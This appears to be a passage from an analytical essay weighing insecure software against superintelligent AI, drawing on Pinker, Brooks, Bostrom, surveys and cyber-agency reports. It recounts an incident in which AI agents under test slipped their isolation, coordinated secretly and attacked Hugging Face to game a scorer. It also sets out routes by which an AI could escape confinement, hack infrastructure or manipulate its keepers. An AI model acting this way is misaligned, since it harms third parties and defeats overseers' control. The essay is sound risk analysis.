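Surveys partly support Tegmark. In the largest recent one, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, although the two achievements sound almost the same. A forecast of more than a century is therefore unusual for tasks but not very unusual for occupations.

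Whether to prepare now depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. Russell asks whether people who detected an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2067 would say it was too soon to worry. Brooks answers by comparing arguments about superintelligence to arguments about magic. He says that since nobody knows how to build it, nobody knows its limits, and its believers can give it any power they like. This was his best argument against early work on the problem, but it is weaker now that researchers can run experiments on models that deceive people, even if those models are much less capable than the machines Russell fears.

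Jaan Tallinn calls a focus on AI's social harms "stunningly parochial", because machines that need neither air nor food could make the planet uninhabitable for people. If such a disaster is at all likely, insecure and exploitative software would be a much smaller concern.

Tallinn relies on expert opinion to judge how likely the danger is. He imagines passengers on a plane who hear that 40% of experts believe there is a bomb on board, and says they would not wait for the other 60% to agree. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports the 2016 survey behind this figure. Researchers in the survey read an argument by Russell about the risks of highly advanced AI and rated how important a problem it raised, and about 40% chose one of the top two ratings. Those ratings did not mean that they expected a catastrophe, so the comparison with a bomb overstates what they believed.

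A different question in the same survey is a better match. Assuming that human-level machines would eventually exist, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The median in 2023 was also 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. Hardly anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of carrying a bomb, so this figure still supports Tallinn's conclusion. His analogy is weaker, because passengers can easily leave a plane and researchers have no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate the danger.

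### Pinker's case against both fears

The publisher groups Steven Pinker with Brooks, but Pinker rejects fears about both surveillance technology and superintelligence. He worries about threats to free speech, yet says "I lose no sleep over technological advances" in the internet, video or AI. He attributes almost all the differences in freedom of thought between times and places to norms and institutions, and almost none to technology.

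His evidence is historical. Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for his pacifist opinions during the First World War, when the most advanced communication technology was the wireless. In the 1950s, when a computer filled a room, hundreds of American writers and scholars suffered professionally for their politics. In the twenty-first century, comedians mock the president on television every night. Countries with the most advanced technology tend to score highest for democracy and human rights.

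This shows that governments can repress people without advanced technology, and that having the technology doesn't make them do it. But the technology may still make a difference to a government that already wants to repress people. In 2019 Human Rights Watch described a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang that combined data from cameras, phones and checkpoints to pick out people for investigation. The authorities' aims explain why they wanted the system, but they could hardly have watched so many people so closely without the combined data. The Xinjiang case is much closer to Brooks's claim that some governments correlate data to suppress dissent.

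Selinger's support for city bans on facial recognition also conflicts with Pinker's advice to watch norms and laws and leave the technology alone. Pinker could answer that a ban is a law and so fits his advice. But the cities passed their bans because they thought facial recognition made abuse easier, which Pinker denies. He also discusses only governments, so his argument doesn't address Brooks's complaint about companies.

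Pinker expects a "culture of safety" to control the dangers of AI. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century, because engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. He considers the scenarios in which an AI floods a town or turns everything into paper clips self-refuting, since they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it.

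If software producers have been as careless as Brooks's chapter says, Pinker can't assume that whoever builds advanced AI will be careful. Both men have some evidence on their side. Airliner software follows strict rules, but CISA still finds "unforgivable" mistakes in commercial products. The difference is probably due to the pressure on producers. The deaths in a plane crash are obvious and regulators can ground the aircraft, but a company that sells insecure software often loses little when someone attacks its customers. Pinker doesn't show that AI developers face pressure like that on aircraft makers, which his argument requires.

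The Mythos 5 incident is also awkward for Pinker's argument, because it happened during a safety test. The testers were doing what he says sensible people would do, but their test gave the model a way to reach strangers. They tightened their procedures, which is the kind of learning he describes, only after making this mistake.

Among the other contributors, the philosopher Daniel Dennett comes closest to sharing Brooks's concern about unreliable software. He wants AI systems to remain tools, and objects to human-like touches that hide their weaknesses. He says their makers should have to look for these weaknesses and publish them, as drug companies list side effects. He also imagines reversing the Turing test so that it tests the human judge, who would get no licence to operate a system until they could find its faults. These proposals are more specific than Brooks's call for moral leadership,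 but they address excessive trust in AI and would do little about a buffer overrun in a power station's software.

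## Whether insecure software and advanced AI are separate dangers

The ranking claim treats insecure software and superintelligence as rival dangers. They may instead be independent, so that fixing one would not change the other. They may compete only for attention and money. Or one may make the other worse.

If the two dangers are independent, it makes sense to rank them, though a ranking needs estimates that Brooks doesn't give. If they compete for funding, the ranking matters more, because money a government spends on the wrong danger can't go to the other. But if insecure software makes advanced AI more dangerous, we can't simply compare the two. Some of the harm an AI could do would come through the flaws Brooks describes, so repairing those flaws would reduce both dangers.

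### How insecure software could help an AI

The case for this connection begins with an objection from Pinker, who writes that an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated. It would need faster processors, the infrastructure that supplies them, and robotic parts to act on the world. He thinks it couldn't get these unless its victims worked to give it control of much of what engineers have built.

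Pinker is right that a program needs some way to act outside its own computer. But Brooks lists electricity, banking, cars and the news among the things that run on attackable software. An intruder in a bank's systems can move money without the bank's cooperation. An AI with money could hire people who didn't know who they were working for. Those people would be cooperating in a sense, without anyone having decided to hand over control.

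The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists hacking among six abilities that would give a machine a strategic advantage. A machine good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws might escape the computer where its makers had confined it. It might also take over computing power across the internet, steal money, or seize infrastructure and military robots.

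Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a more recent version in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, where they summarise the case for existential risk. If a superintelligence pursued the wrong goal, people would try to correct it or shut it down, but it could "exploit unknown vulnerabilities", manipulate complex systems and predict what people would do, making it virtually impossible for them to regain control.

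Insecure software makes harm easier to cause, but it doesn't give a machine a reason to cause it. If a machine's goals matched people's, a flaw in a bank's software would not give it any more reason to rob the bank. Insecure software may also matter less for the most capable machines, which could find flaws in software that the best engineers considered safe, or get what they wanted without hacking. It matters most for AI systems that are dangerous only because the software around them is easy to break into, and these would arrive before a superintelligence.

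### The break-in at Hugging Face

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

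According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Some of the tasks were impossible because the test's developers had included flaws that no one could exploit in the required way. The agents had soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

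OpenAI took about a week to discover what had happened. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The incident weakens Pinker's objection, since nobody at either company agreed to the attack and the agents gained access through flaws in ordinary systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases, including OpenAI's, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that had been left exposed.

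But people had cooperated to some extent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them far more computing time than its customers can buy, and ran them without the safeguards it puts on public products. The agents were also far from superintelligent, as their pointless attack shows. Breaking into one company's servers falls far short of controlling power stations or building processors, and METR found no sign that the agents had such goals.

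METR's figures are estimates. Its investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". Even so, there is little doubt that hundreds of agents took part.

### People who attack with AI

Advanced AI can also make insecure software more dangerous, and there is more evidence for this. Most of it concerns people who use AI as a tool. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers had adopted software written for testing an organisation's defences and ran it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly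 used one such tool in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

The agency described these attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel. The attackers exploited familiar kinds of weakness, and their tools could do only what a typical attacker could already do. The attacks were also easy to detect because they were noisy, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. It said that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

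These findings don't show an AI pursuing its own goals. The NCSC says in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed and scale of what they do. That would worsen the danger Brooks sees in insecure software without bringing superintelligence closer.

The reassurance about good practice also depends on people following it. Many organisations take weeks to install a fix, and the NCSC says AI can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC complains that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to AI that can exploit longstanding weaknesses. Brooks made the same complaint about software producers, though his complaint did not involve AI.

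### A network with no planted way in

A week after the NCSC's November account, AISI published results that weaken the argument from good practice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no way in planted by its designers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation, but that network was small and weakly defended.

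OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all twelve runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

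The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, by the technology site KBY Technologies, quotes the NCSC as saying the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, and it expected open models to reach a similar level during 2027.

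The NCSC's two statements are compatible, because the November one described what attackers were doing with cheap models and the December one described what the best models could do in a test. If the cheap models catch up, as the NCSC expects, real attacks may fairly soon stop fitting the description "not novel".

AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, says it lets people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The maintainers of the Linux kernel alone fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But David Chismon, one of the agency's senior technologists, expects attackers to gain more for now, because defenders can't yet rely on AI to act by itself. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again or find another target, while a hospital that lets an AI reconfigure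 its network may lose access to patients' records if the AI gets it wrong.

### What secure software would leave open

Even if length checks and memory-safe languages made software perfectly secure, they would not stop an AI from manipulating people. Bostrom's six abilities also include social manipulation, which might let a confined machine recruit outside supporters or persuade its keepers to release it.

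People also give AI systems access willingly. A company that wants an AI agent to pay its bills has to let it use the company's bank account. If the agent misuses the account, it is using permission it already has. Good security practice includes limiting how much the agent may spend without approval. But every limit makes the agent less useful, so companies have a reason to loosen them.

Brooks's other danger, profiling, could help an AI persuade people by giving it information about what they read, fear and buy. The AI could get this information by breaking into a company's records, but it wouldn't need to if the company had already given it access.

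More secure software would therefore reduce the danger from advanced AI by closing one route to harm, and perhaps by giving people more time to notice a problem. But value alignment would remain unsolved, and solving it wouldn't fix a power station's software, which people could still attack with ordinary tools.

### Whether the warnings compete for attention

Efforts to address two dangers can compete for money even when the dangers make each other worse. Critics of existential-risk warnings often say that these warnings distract people from harms already under way. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons,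 and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

In each study, participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a uniform style so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

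The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and participants in every group of the third study considered those harms more likely than existential ones.

In the second study, though, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. So the experiments give no good evidence of distraction, but they don't rule out a small effect on this measure.

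The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi describe were mainly bias, misinformation and job losses rather than insecure software, so the results apply to Brooks's dangers only by analogy. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a minister with a fixed budget can't fund everything. Five headlines may also have less effect than years of news coverage.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the study's findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the same study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

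Swoboda and colleagues, who consider some of these wider effects, find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the surge of investment in AI. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, and add that extra investment could pay for work on both present and future harms. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and Tallinn helped found and which campaigns on existential risk, so they have a stake in the debate. But their critics still have to show that money or legislative time moved from present harms to speculative ones.

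Attention to advanced AI has helped with insecure software in at least one case. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to disconnect systems that didn't need to be on the internet and to install fixes on the rest within hours instead of days. Following this advice would protect them from ordinary criminals as well as from AI.
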